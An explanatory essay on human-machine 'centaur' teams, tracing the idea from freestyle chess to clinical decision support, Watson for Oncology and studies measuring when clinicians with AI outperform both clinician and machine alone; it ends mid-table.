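# Centaur teams of clinicians and machines in clinical decision support

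## The centaur idea and the question it raises for medicine

A centaur team is a human expert and a machine that both contribute to the same decisions. In medicine, the human is a clinician, and the machine is a program that estimates what is wrong with a patient, what is likely to happen to them, or which treatment would help. The name comes from chess, where people began entering tournaments jointly with their computers in the 2000s. Goldstein, Lawrence and Miner brought the idea into medicine in 2017 with what they called the centaur care model. The hope is that if clinicians and programs err on different patients, each can catch some of the other's errors and the pair will do better than either alone. That hope first seemed to come true in chess, though the chess record is longer and odder than the version medical readers usually see.

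### Advanced and freestyle chess

World chess champion Garry Kasparov narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he explains that he then proposed having people and computers play as partners, because each seemed to be good where the other was weak. In 1998, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match of what he called "Advanced Chess", in which each player could consult a PC running chess software. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the machine wiping out his advantage in calculating tactics.

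The León match suggests that a machine can even out a difference in skill between two players, though it lasted only six games. Because both sides had the same help, the match does not show whether a human with a machine beats the machine alone.

The 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess server came closer to that test, because its rules allowed any mixture of people and computers, including computers alone. According to Kasparov, human–machine teams dominated even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a special-purpose chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and a strong colleague, who also used computers.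 Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher than the winners.

The pair later described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They began each move with a short list of candidates, usually three or fewer, taken from their own experience or from moves their engines (chess-playing programs) agreed on. They split the candidates between them, analysed separately, and then compared the promising lines across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. They also watched for the "horizon effect", in which an engine stops calculating just before a line turns good or bad. At one point in the only decisive game of the final, nearly every engine rated a small pawn move highest. The pair played a queen move instead, because it would force their opponent to misplace his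 queen, and they won.

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an "inferior process". He inferred that how the partners worked together had mattered more than how strong either was. That is a fair reading, but it rests on one tournament and a final with one decisive game. Although the winners were weak chess players, they were also experts at computer chess. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games with the opening that won the final, and both men had a detailed knowledge of their engines that many grandmasters lacked.

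### What happened as the engines grew stronger

The results were less clear a year later. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that a team driven by the Hydra machine won the second event, ahead of Vasik Rajlich playing with his own engine, Rybka. Rybka playing alone came third in a field of about 150. The organisers planned longer games for the next event so that the humans could play a more constructive role, which suggests that humans needed time to contribute. In 2007, Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reported that a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. It came only sixth in the final, which Rajlich and his wife Iweta, also a titled player, won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

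Tournament placings are noisy, so it is useful to check the quality of the moves as well. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later, stronger engine to analyze games from all eight freestyle events of 2005–2008 and a roughly equal number of games that computers had played alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked all the performances by how often the moves matched the later engine's choice, but just under half when he ranked them by the average size of the errors. The teams of that period were therefore at least competitive with the machines, and the size of their advantage depended on the measure.

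Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, offer a reason why such an advantage fades. (They also write that a centaur consistently took first place in those years, which is hard to reconcile with Hydra's win in 2006.) Their teams consisted entirely of programs. They paired Maia, which was trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the "manager", picked one of their moves. Over 1,000 games against another engine, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and a version of Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. The pair averaged up to 0.50 with a strong chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only on the results of the pair's games.

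When Leela was replaced with stronger and stronger versions, the gain shrank, and in the more unequal teams both managers failed to beat Leela alone. Yet an "oracle", a manager allowed to play out each choice in advance against the actual opponent, still achieved a considerable gain. The weaker partner still had the better move in a small number of important positions, but no realistic manager could tell which positions those were. A program that imitates human moves is a poor substitute for a person with three engines and a plan, so the result is only suggestive about real centaurs.

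A clean test of whether a human still adds anything to a top engine would be a long match, on equal hardware, between an engine and the same engine assisted by an expert. Most of the debate relies instead on correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, so every serious competitor is a centaur. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, in which players drew 119 of the 136 games in the final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error and writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win. A few years earlier, he could still win by finding opening moves that the engines of the time had missed. Now that engines use neural networks, he thinks the main remaining human hope is slow manoeuvring in fixed positions, beyond the depth to which an engine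 calculates. His main example of this approach, a game from the world final, lasted 119 moves and ended in a draw. He also told American Chess Magazine (2023) that players must stop letting personal taste override sound openings, which implies that human choices can now cause losses.

Programmers and players on forums mostly agree with him about the trend. In Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, attributed the federation's recent rule changes to the engines' very high draw rate. A poster in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) would not have been surprised if the next final produced only one win, because someone miscopied an engine's move. But one contributor to *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine* holds that openings that engines misjudge still exist, though they have become rare, and a former highly ranked player in the LessWrong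 discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* argues that people do add something, but only by spending a lot of time.

These are opinions, and the game results are weaker evidence than they look. Draws between centaurs don't directly show how a centaur would do against an engine alone, and if sound play nearly always leads to a draw, a small human contribution would not affect the score. The one direct comparison at hand is a 2017 freestyle event, in which an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur third. It seems safe to say that the human contribution has become small. It is likely zero in fast games, but that is unproven for slow ones. The Marginal Revolution post *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) adds that the human's main job in a centaur team was to choose between engines that disagreed, and that a program now does this too. Teams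 are still useful in chess, but they no longer need a human member. A DeepMind group combined up to ten differently trained systems into one that played better than AlphaZero, the company's well-known chess program, did alone.

The literature on medicine and human–machine work mentions little of this later history. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, quote Kasparov's line about process in their case for centaurs in medicine and elsewhere. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, still present freestyle chess as proof that a human and a machine together outperform either alone. That was true for a few years, while the partners were close enough in strength and the games were slow enough.

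### Decision support, and two ways for a team to win

Most machines that clinicians work with today are clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Oncologists, for example, need to judge how long a patient is likely to live when they consider whether another round of chemotherapy makes sense and when to talk about the end of life, but they find it hard to judge well. *How to More Closely Intertwine Clinicians and Their Algorithms in Patient Care* (Levins, 2019) reports a talk by Ravi Parikh, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who was studying algorithms that predict death among cancer patients. In the simplest arrangement, the program computes a risk from the patient's record, and the oncologist sees it before the visit and decides what to do. Parikh also described a closer arrangement, in which the algorithm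 uses the clinician's own estimate to revise its prediction.

Judging a centaur team requires comparing it with two baselines, the clinician alone and the machine alone, on the same patients. If the team does better than the clinician alone, that is augmentation. If it also does better than the machine alone, that is synergy, which many papers call complementarity.

Suppose an oncologist and a program each predict which of 100 patients will die within six months, and 20 of the patients die in that time. The figures below are invented and include two possible results for the team.

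| | Deaths correctly predicted (of 20) | Survivors wrongly predicted to die (of 80) | Right predictions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist alone | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Machine alone | 14 | 14 | 80 |
| Team, result A | 13 | 17 | 76 |
| Team, result B | 16 | 12 | 84 |

Result A is augmentation without synergy. The program helped the oncologist make six more correct predictions, so a trial that compared only "oncologist" with "oncologist plus program" would look successful. But the program alone would have made four more correct predictions than the team, so the oncologist must have overruled it in some cases when it was correct. Result B is synergy, which is possible only if the oncologist is right about some patients on whom the program is wrong, and the team can identify those patients often enough. The chess managers failed to meet the second requirement.

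The last column of the table shows accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. Accuracy can mislead when the outcome is uncommon. A program that predicted survival for everybody would have 80% accuracy here but be useless. Researchers therefore also report sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the test identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the test correctly rules out. The oncologist has a sensitivity of 10 in 20, or 50%, and a specificity of 60 in 80, or 75%. The machine has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 82.5%.

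A program that predicts which patients will die usually produces a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will die but also flags more of those who will not. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. With 20 deaths and 80 survivors, there are 1,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 80% means that the model puts 1,280 of them in the right order, counting a tie as half.

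AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether its risk estimates are accurate. A model that gave every patient who died a 3% risk and every survivor 2% would have a perfect AUC, and an oncologist who took those numbers at face value would reassure 20 dying people. AUC is also hard to compare with a clinician's yes-or-no judgment, which gives one sensitivity and one specificity, while a risk score gives a different pair at each threshold. As in Regan's freestyle games, a team can do better on one measure and worse on another, so a claim of synergy means little unless the measure is known.

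### Where a clinic differs from a chessboard

Clinical work differs from chess in several ways, but only some of these differences give clinicians reason to expect a better outcome than human players had in the later years of centaur chess.

The difference between chess and medicine that most favours the human is information. Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game" because both players see everything. The engine has the whole position too, so a human partner can never know a fact about it that the engine lacks. A program that predicts death from a medical record has only the record, while the oncologist has also watched the patient struggle out of a chair and perhaps heard from a daughter that he stopped eating last week. Parikh's list of obstacles, as Levins reports it, includes both the machine's inadequate access to information and the clinician's biases and high variability.

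Outcomes in medicine are uncertain even when the judgement is good. If a patient with a 30% risk of dying lives, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, and it takes many patients to find out whether the forecaster is any good. This makes it hard for clinicians to learn when to trust themselves over the machine. Saghafian and Idan review research suggesting that intuition can outperform statistical rules when data are incomplete or time is short, but that people should trust it only where the environment is stable and feedback is reliable. Cramton and Stephen got a result after every game and could practise against chess engines as often as they liked. An oncologist learns how a forecast turned out months later, if at all, and by then the treatment may have changed the outcome.

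Medicine also lacks the single fixed goal that chess has. Of two patients with the same six-month prognosis, one may reasonably want a last course of chemotherapy and the other may want to go home. Accuracy, sensitivity and AUC measure the quality of a prediction, but they cannot measure the quality of the choice, which depends on what the patient values. Forecasting better than the doctor therefore does not give a program a better claim to decide.

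Finally, somebody has to answer for a medical decision. When rumours spread in 2005 that the New Hampshire amateurs had secret help, Kasparov joked to ChessBase that the rules would probably cover even help from the devil: "Only the moves they played count." In a hospital, who made the decision and why also matter, since the clinician who signs the order may have to defend it to the patient's family or in court. Lazaros and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Parikh told his audience that no one in their right mind was thinking of letting algorithms dictate decisions for patients. For many decisions, then, a hospital could not use the machine alone, but it still needs the machine's solo result as a baseline. A hospital that requires an oncologist's review and ends up with result A loses four correct predictions in every hundred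 to that oversight, and it can find this out only by measuring the machine alone.

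## The centaur care model of Goldstein, Lawrence and Miner

The centaur idea entered medicine through cancer care in 2017, when Ian Goldstein, Julie Lawrence and Adam Miner published *Human-Machine Collaboration in Cancer and Beyond: The Centaur Care Model* in JAMA Oncology. The paper is a proposal not backed by a trial. All three were at Stanford University's Clinical Excellence Research Center (CERC), whose fellows redesign the care of one kind of patient at a time. The center's *CERC Design Fellowship Alumni* lists them as the oncology fellows of 2015–2016: a physician with a public health degree (Goldstein), a business graduate (Lawrence) and a psychologist (Miner).

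Stanford CERC's summary of its oncology project, *Oncology Care Regardless of Prognosis*, describes how clinicians and software would divide the work. It does not mention the article or its authors, or use the word "centaur", so the link between the project and the article is an inference from the fellowship list and the subject. The design below is the project's and may differ from the article's.

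### A cheaper way to run cancer care

The project started from the high and rising cost of cancer care. According to Stanford CERC, doctors' choices of therapy are a main driver of cancer spending, and their use of costly drugs, tests and procedures varies up to threefold with no benefit to patients. At present, a highly trained physician works out a separate solution for each patient. The centre argues that this approach cannot cope with more complex treatments, more patients and an expected shortage of doctors.

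Under the redesign, the oncologist and the patient first choose a treatment together. If the treatment is common, later visits follow clinical pathway software, which lays out a standard course of care based on published research into outcomes. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who treat patients but have less training than a doctor) conducts most of these visits, with an oncologist in support. The oncologist uses the time saved to care for patients whom no pathway fits. A standing group of oncologists from several sites meets to review how well the pathways are working and revise them.

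A woman with a common breast cancer, for example, might agree with her oncologist on a course of chemotherapy. If her blood counts are low at the third visit, the nurse practitioner applies the pathway's rule for low counts. If she then develops a heart problem that the pathway does not cover, she goes back to the oncologist. The software handles the routine steps in the middle of treatment, while people choose the goal, deal with exceptions and rewrite the rules.

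At most visits, then, the human in this centaur is not the most expert person available. The arrangement is closer to Kasparov's weak human with a good process than to a grandmaster with an engine. The obvious comparison for judging its success is between a nurse practitioner with software and an oncologist without it. If patients do equally well at lower cost, the redesign has worked, even without synergy between the nurse practitioner and the software.

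Stanford CERC puts the net saving at $32 billion a year, or 0.89% of the $3.6 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2018. That must be a projection, since the country has not adopted the model, and the summary gives no results for patients.

### What the model takes for granted

A design like this depends on several assumptions that experiments can test, the most basic being that the clinician and the software have different strengths. Software can apply the same rule on every visit, which people do badly, but the clinician has to contribute something too. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite a program for reading eye scans that made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient history and notes they would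 normally use. Their advantage in that case was extra information, which a later program might also have.

Someone also has to notice when a patient has left the pathway and when the software's advice is wrong. The Stanford design gives much of this job to the less specialised clinician, who may find it harder than the oncologist would. Even doctors may not do it well, according to an essay published in JAMA on August 14, 2026. As Medical Economics summarises it, AI could within a few years give better care than physicians working alone or with AI, and physicians who oversee it might make the results worse. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the reason is that clinicians are sometimes unreliable judges of when to trust a model. The essay is an opinion piece and cannot settle the question, but a centaur team has little point if its human member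 mostly overrules the machine when the machine is right.

The interface must deliver advice in time for the clinician to use it, and in a form they can check quickly enough that the software still saves time. Proposals tend to lack detail on this. Two years after the centaur article, Miner, Shah and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* that specific forms of collaboration between clinicians and AI "remain vague", and set out four approaches for mental health care.

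The last assumption is that oncologists will spend the saved time on difficult patients. The design works as intended only if they do, but hospital management could just as easily give them more patients.

### A new form of paternalism?

Paternalism in medicine means deciding for patients, for their own good, without giving their wishes proper weight. A letter to JAMA Oncology raised the question of whether human–machine collaboration was a new form of paternalism, and Goldstein, Lawrence and Miner (2018) replied in the April issue with *Human-Machine Collaboration*. PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, lists the reply under "Paternalism" and "Personal Autonomy" but has no abstract for it, so the public record includes the question but not either side's reasons.

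Whatever the authors wrote, the Stanford design partly answers the worry about paternalism, because the patient and the oncologist choose the treatment before the pathway software takes over, so the software does not pick the goal. But a patient who accepted months of nausea for a better chance of cure may change her mind when the nausea comes, or when a scan brings bad news. If by then her visits consist of a nurse practitioner working through a standard sequence, the question of whether to go on at all may not come up unless the pathway includes it, so the risk of paternalism depends partly on which questions the designers put into the software.

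### Watson for Oncology

The same argument applied to a much larger target, IBM's Watson for Oncology. According to CURE's *as large as life using artificial intelligence in cancer care*, IBM began selling Watson as a virtual oncologist in 2014, three years after it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Some people predicted that it would beat human oncologists because it could hold every published cancer study in memory.

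In *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined what such a system does to shared decision making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, quotes her account of how Watson worked. The program took details such as age, cancer stage, test results and other illnesses from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added what was missing. Watson then drew on more than 300 journals, more than 200 textbooks and its training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. It listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), with links to the literature.

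Watson ranked the options by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without signs of the cancer. The doctor could see information on side effects, but it did not determine the order. Suppose, using invented figures, that treatment A keeps 60% of patients free of disease for five years but often causes lasting numbness in the hands, while treatment B does so for 55% and rarely causes numbness. Watson would rank A first. A violinist who understood the evidence might well still choose B to protect her hands.

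McDougall argues that if value judgements of this kind are fixed and covert, medicine risks moving back towards paternalism. She wants such systems to be made "value-flexible" rather than avoided, so that they respond to the individual patient's goals and help the doctor discuss them. In the example, the program would ask about side effects before it ranked anything, and the violinist would see B at the top.

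The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci answers by distinguishing advice from decisions. He and his colleagues point out that Watson was a support tool, so authority remained, at least in theory, with the clinician and the patient. An oncologist who reads that treatment A offers longer disease-free survival can still recommend treatment B. On this view, the ranking is one piece of evidence, and the patient's values are considered afterwards, as they always have been.

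That correctly describes who signs the order, but it underrates the effect of a ranked list, as Di Nucci and colleagues themselves largely concede. They write that because Watson offered solutions as well as retrieving papers, clinicians could give it anything from very little say to full control. They also accept that IBM's choice of disease-free survival was a corporate decision that made a contested goal the default. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often, in practice, doctors and patients depart from the top of the list when the patient's goals call for it. Researchers could study this by observing consultations.

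A program that learns from enough patients could predict more exactly than any guideline how this violinist would respond to A and to B. This is a possible further defence, since her care would be more individual in that sense, but somebody would still have to ask her how much she minds losing the feeling in her fingers.

### What agreement with experts can show

Early studies of Watson mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a group of oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues collect the results. In India, concordance was 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. In Thailand it was 83% overall and 76% for breast cancer, and the researchers attributed some of the disagreement to local oncologists' preference for non-American guidelines. Studies in South Korea found much lower agreement, around 40%, and the hospitals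 there did not adopt the system. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen also decided against it after a pilot, partly because of poor agreement.

The Indian and Thai studies counted a case as concordant if the experts' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber sections, so a longer list of options made agreement more likely. IBM funded the Indian study, and IBM employees appear to have co-written the Thai one.

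A deeper problem is that concordance is a poor measure of augmentation or synergy, because a program that always agreed with the oncologist could never correct her. The important cases are the disagreements, but the studies could not show who was right in them. A later test can often settle whether a diagnosis was correct, but the best guide to a treatment is usually a randomised trial in similar patients, and for many patients no such trial exists. Watson's makers relied instead on the preferences of the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors, which made those doctors the standard that a better system would have to surpass.

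Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for delegating a task. Strategic delegation means giving it to someone who does it better, such as a plumber. Economic delegation means giving it to someone who does it well enough, to free one's own time. High concordance is reasonable evidence that economic delegation is justified, but almost no evidence that strategic delegation is. The Stanford project relies mainly on the economic reason, so a study showing that pathway-led visits match the oncologist's own decisions would help its case, though it would not show that the team makes better decisions than the oncologist.

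Even the economic case fails if the advice is unsafe. In 2018 several news outlets reported that IBM's internal documents described Watson as often giving "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Di Nucci and colleagues conclude that hospitals should delegate at most advice, not decisions. (One sentence in their conclusion reverses this, apparently by mistake.) They also worry that doctors will rely on the program too much. They argue that an oncologist who defends a treatment by telling the patient it was Watson's first choice may be worse than one who says "It's my first choice", because the patient can at least challenge a person in the room.

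Bjerring and Busch make the same point from the opposite assumption, that the machine really is better. A general practitioner who cannot interpret a scan ought to accept the opinion of a specialist who can. By the same reasoning, they argue, a clinician is obliged, other things being equal, to follow a program that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any specialist. But many of the best programs are black boxes, whose workings no human can meaningfully understand. A clinician who follows one cannot tell the patient why it recommends A over B, so clinician and patient cannot weigh the reasons together. In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch allow that, on one understanding of the term, this would be a new type of "epistemic paternalism", which is close to the question put to Goldstein and his colleagues.

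The conflict affects some centaurs more than others. Pathway software that applies published rules can show the rule and the study behind it, while a neural network that reads scans usually cannot. According to the argument, the obligation to follow the machine also weakens when the clinician has relevant information that the machine lacks. If clinicians never had such information, a dutiful clinician would accept all the advice, and the team would perform the same as the machine alone.

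### When the centaur is an algorithm

Later writers have used "centaur" so loosely that it can be unclear whether they mean a team. Lazaros and colleagues describe a framework by Tang with six models for creating human–AI centaurs. In *The Centaur Compact*, the oncologist Flora uses the image to ask whom medical schools should admit once information is nearly free.

Saghafian and Idan give "centaur" a precise and much narrower meaning. They compare human–machine arrangements to two businesses, which can form a partnership or merge. A doctor who accepts or rejects a program's advice is in a partnership, which they class as "human-in-the-loop". A centaur is like a merger because it is a single model that has learned from both human intuition and data. The human input must be subjective, such as opinions or past decisions, and must directly shape the model's internal parameters. The designers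 must also limit the influence of this input so that poor intuition does not spoil good data.

One method adds expert judgement to the data a model uses to predict a patient's outcome. Experts judge a set of patients, and the designers add each judgement to the patient's record, x, as an extra item. The model then learns from past outcomes how much weight to give that item. This requires an expert's judgement for every new patient too, so the designers can instead train a second model to imitate the experts. For a new patient, the second model produces h(x), an estimate of what an expert would have said, and the main model makes its prediction from x and h(x) together. The Mayo Clinic study of transplant patients that Saghafian and Idan cite as their main medical success used this approach.

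In the first version, an expert who examines the patient may notice something that is not in the record, such as difficulty getting out of a chair, and the expert's judgement brings that observation into the model. The second version uses an imitation of that judgement, h(x), which is calculated from the record alone and so adds no new facts about the patient. The imitation can still improve predictions, because experts' habits of judgement may point the model to patterns that it would otherwise need far more data to find, but no clinician takes part in the decision. Levins reports that Parikh described an arrangement in which an algorithm revises its prediction using human inputs. This is closer to the first version because it keeps the clinician involved.

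By this definition, the Stanford design would not be a centaur. Sending standard patients down a pathway and unusual ones to an oncologist is what Saghafian and Idan call workload partitioning, one of the human-in-the-loop methods they contrast with centaurs. They count language models that developers have tuned with human feedback, so a chatbot could be a centaur by itself, while a doctor consulting an ordinary risk calculator would not be part of one. Such a model may be very useful, but when it beats the best algorithm and the best expert, this shows only that human judgement is good training material. Before paying for both a clinician and a machine, a hospital still needs to know whether the clinician improves on what the machine does alone.

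### The reverse centaur

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow coined "reverse centaur" for a person who has to serve a machine. Papanikitas (2026), in *Don't be a reverse centaur!*, applies the term to general practice. He describes a centaur as someone who chooses to use technology for things that matter to them, and a reverse centaur as someone conscripted to help a machine at its inhuman pace. The standard examples are warehouse workers and delivery drivers. He sees the beginnings of this in GP surgeries where tasks follow each other so closely that doctors have no time to think, catch up or go to the bathroom.

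The same technology can put a doctor in either position. Papanikitas repeats another contributor's example from his journal, a self-driving car that takes a tired GP home. The car helps the GP until the employer treats the journey as extra working time. He also reports a distinction between language models used as secretaries, which organise what the doctor already knows, and those used as physicians, which produce new clinical interpretations. The limits of working with a machine are clearer in the second role, when the stakes are high.

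His editorial is an argument without measurements, but it raises a question that accuracy figures can't answer, which is whether clinicians have the time and freedom to correct the software. Two clinics could run the same pathway software with the same results for patients. In one, the nurse practitioner sees twelve patients a day, can leave the pathway whenever she thinks it is wrong, and can call the oncologist over. In the other, the nurse practitioner sees thirty, has to justify every departure in writing, and signs whatever is on the screen because the next patient is waiting, though she is still legally responsible for the decisions.

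## When a team can beat both of its members

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, somebody weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule weighs them, for example by adding up points for age, diagnosis and test scores, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found that the rules usually did at least as well as the clinicians.

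In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6–16%, with the rest close to a tie. Meehl put the figure for clinicians lower, at no more than 5% of those studies, in a later preface to his book, quoted in the online *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A separate review of 67 mental health studies found a 13% advantage for statistics in its strictest set of comparisons.

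All of these figures compare a person alone with a rule alone, so they give the two baselines for a centaur team but not the team's performance.

Meehl described a case in which a person ought to overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and how introverted he is. If his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the 90%. Researchers still use the term "broken leg" for a fact that the formula doesn't include, that settles the question, and that nobody could mistake for something else.

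Few facts in a clinic are that clear. An oncologist who overrules a program's poor prognosis because the patient looks well may have noticed something the program missed, or may have wrongly persuaded herself that this patient is an exception. How much she adds to the program therefore depends on how often she is right to overrule it.

### Eight ways a judgement can go

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly how many need to be real. They consider yes-or-no questions with a known answer, such as whether a scan shows a tear. The clinician answers alone, sees the machine's answer, then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight possible reliance patterns. The codes below use 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order clinician, machine, final decision. The counts come from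 two of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyse.

| Code | Clinician at first | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
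| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Pattern 100 is automation bias, in which the clinician abandons a right answer to follow wrong advice. In pattern 010, the clinician keeps a wrong answer even though the machine gave the right one.

To compare the team with the machine, subtract the machine's right answers from the team's. Patterns 111 and 011 count for both, so they cancel out, which leaves:

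team − machine = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The same subtraction for the clinician alone gives:

team − clinician = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

Synergy means both results are above zero. The last bracket is the same in both lines and covers unusual cases in which the clinician and machine agree but the final decision differs from theirs. If the team never departs from a shared judgement, a condition Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, that bracket is zero and only two comparisons matter.

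Human correction requires that when the final decision follows the clinician against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right, so 101 must exceed 010. Algorithmic correction requires that when the final decision follows the machine against the clinician, the clinician is wrong more often than right, so 011 must exceed 100. The first theorem is that, under Agreement, the two corrections together are necessary and sufficient for synergy.

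Their fourth theorem drops the assumption of Agreement. Synergy then requires both 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 to be larger than 110 − 001, the net number of cases the team gets wrong by departing from its members' shared judgement. If such departures help more often than they hurt, that number is negative, and positive values of the first two differences are more than enough for synergy.

These theorems rearrange the definition of synergy, so they hold for any team on any set of cases but don't explain how a hospital could achieve it. They are useful because they show which counts to compare. When the machine is more accurate than the clinician and Agreement holds, only one comparison is needed. The machine's advantage means that 010 + 011 is larger than 100 + 101. If 101 is also larger than 010, then 011 must be larger than 100, so human correction implies algorithmic correction. A hospital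 whose program is more accurate than its clinicians could therefore test for synergy by checking whether the clinicians' overrides are right more than half the time.

Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", meaning that clinicians accept right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. A team can meet this standard and still do worse than the program alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician and a program disagree about 100 patients and the program is right about 70 of them. The clinician accepts the advice for 40 of those 70 and rejects it for 20 of the other 30, so she meets the standard. But the team is right about 60 patients, while the program alone would be right about 70, because only 20 of her 50 overrides were correct.

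### Knee scans and bowel videos

The knee data come from an experiment in *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), where 12 specialist radiologists read MRI scans. Adding up the patterns in the table gives 1,181 right answers for the radiologists' first judgements (76%), 1,242 for the machine (80%) and 1,196 for the final decisions (77%). The advice helped the radiologists slightly, so this is augmentation, but the team got 46 fewer answers right than the machine.

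Most of that shortfall comes from the overrides. The radiologists were right to reject the machine's advice 202 times and wrong to reject it 238 times, a net loss of 36. The other 10 come from cases where the radiologist and the machine first agreed. Radiologists switched from a shared right answer to a wrong one 11 times, and from a shared wrong answer to a right one only once. Algorithmic correction did hold, since radiologists who changed their minds to match the machine were right 46 times and wrong 21 times, but there were few such changes.

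When the radiologists disagreed with the machine, they kept their answer almost as often when they were wrong (84% of the time) as when they were right (91%). If they had accepted correct advice in 47 more cases without accepting any more wrong advice, the team would have beaten the machine.

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal growths in 504 video clips with advice from a working AI tool. Their initial diagnoses were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the tool and 80% for the team. When the endoscopists disagreed with the tool, they kept their answer 64% of the time if they were right and 23% of the time if they were wrong. They gave up more right answers than the radiologists did, including 540 that they abandoned to follow wrong advice, so automation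 bias was common. They still gained more than they lost, because they accepted right advice 827 times.

Campagner and colleagues link this ability to metacognitive sensitivity, or being more confident when one is right than when one is wrong. This is separate from diagnostic skill, so two equally accurate doctors could form very different centaur teams if only one of them can tell which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong. Designers may be able to help, for example with displays that show which of the program's outputs are uncertain.

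The endoscopists could still have done much better. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes comparing a team with whichever partner does better on each case, a stricter benchmark than the partner that does better overall. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist or the tool was right in 87% of readings, so perfect choices between their answers would have added another seven points. For the knee scans, the figure is 95%, while the team achieved 77%. By this standard, a team that only chooses between its members' answers can never show synergy, because even perfect choices would only equal the benchmark. Hospitals deciding between a program and a team also can't obtain a team that always chooses correctly, so the benchmark makes more sense as an upper limit than as a pass mark.

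### All seven studies

The table below gives the results of all seven studies, calculated from the published counts. "Overrides right" is the percentage of times the clinician was correct when keeping an answer that the machine disagreed with. "Switches right" is the percentage of times the clinician was correct when switching to the machine's answer. Human correction requires the first figure to be above 50%, and algorithmic correction requires the second to be above 50%.

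| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Team | Overrides right | Switches right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
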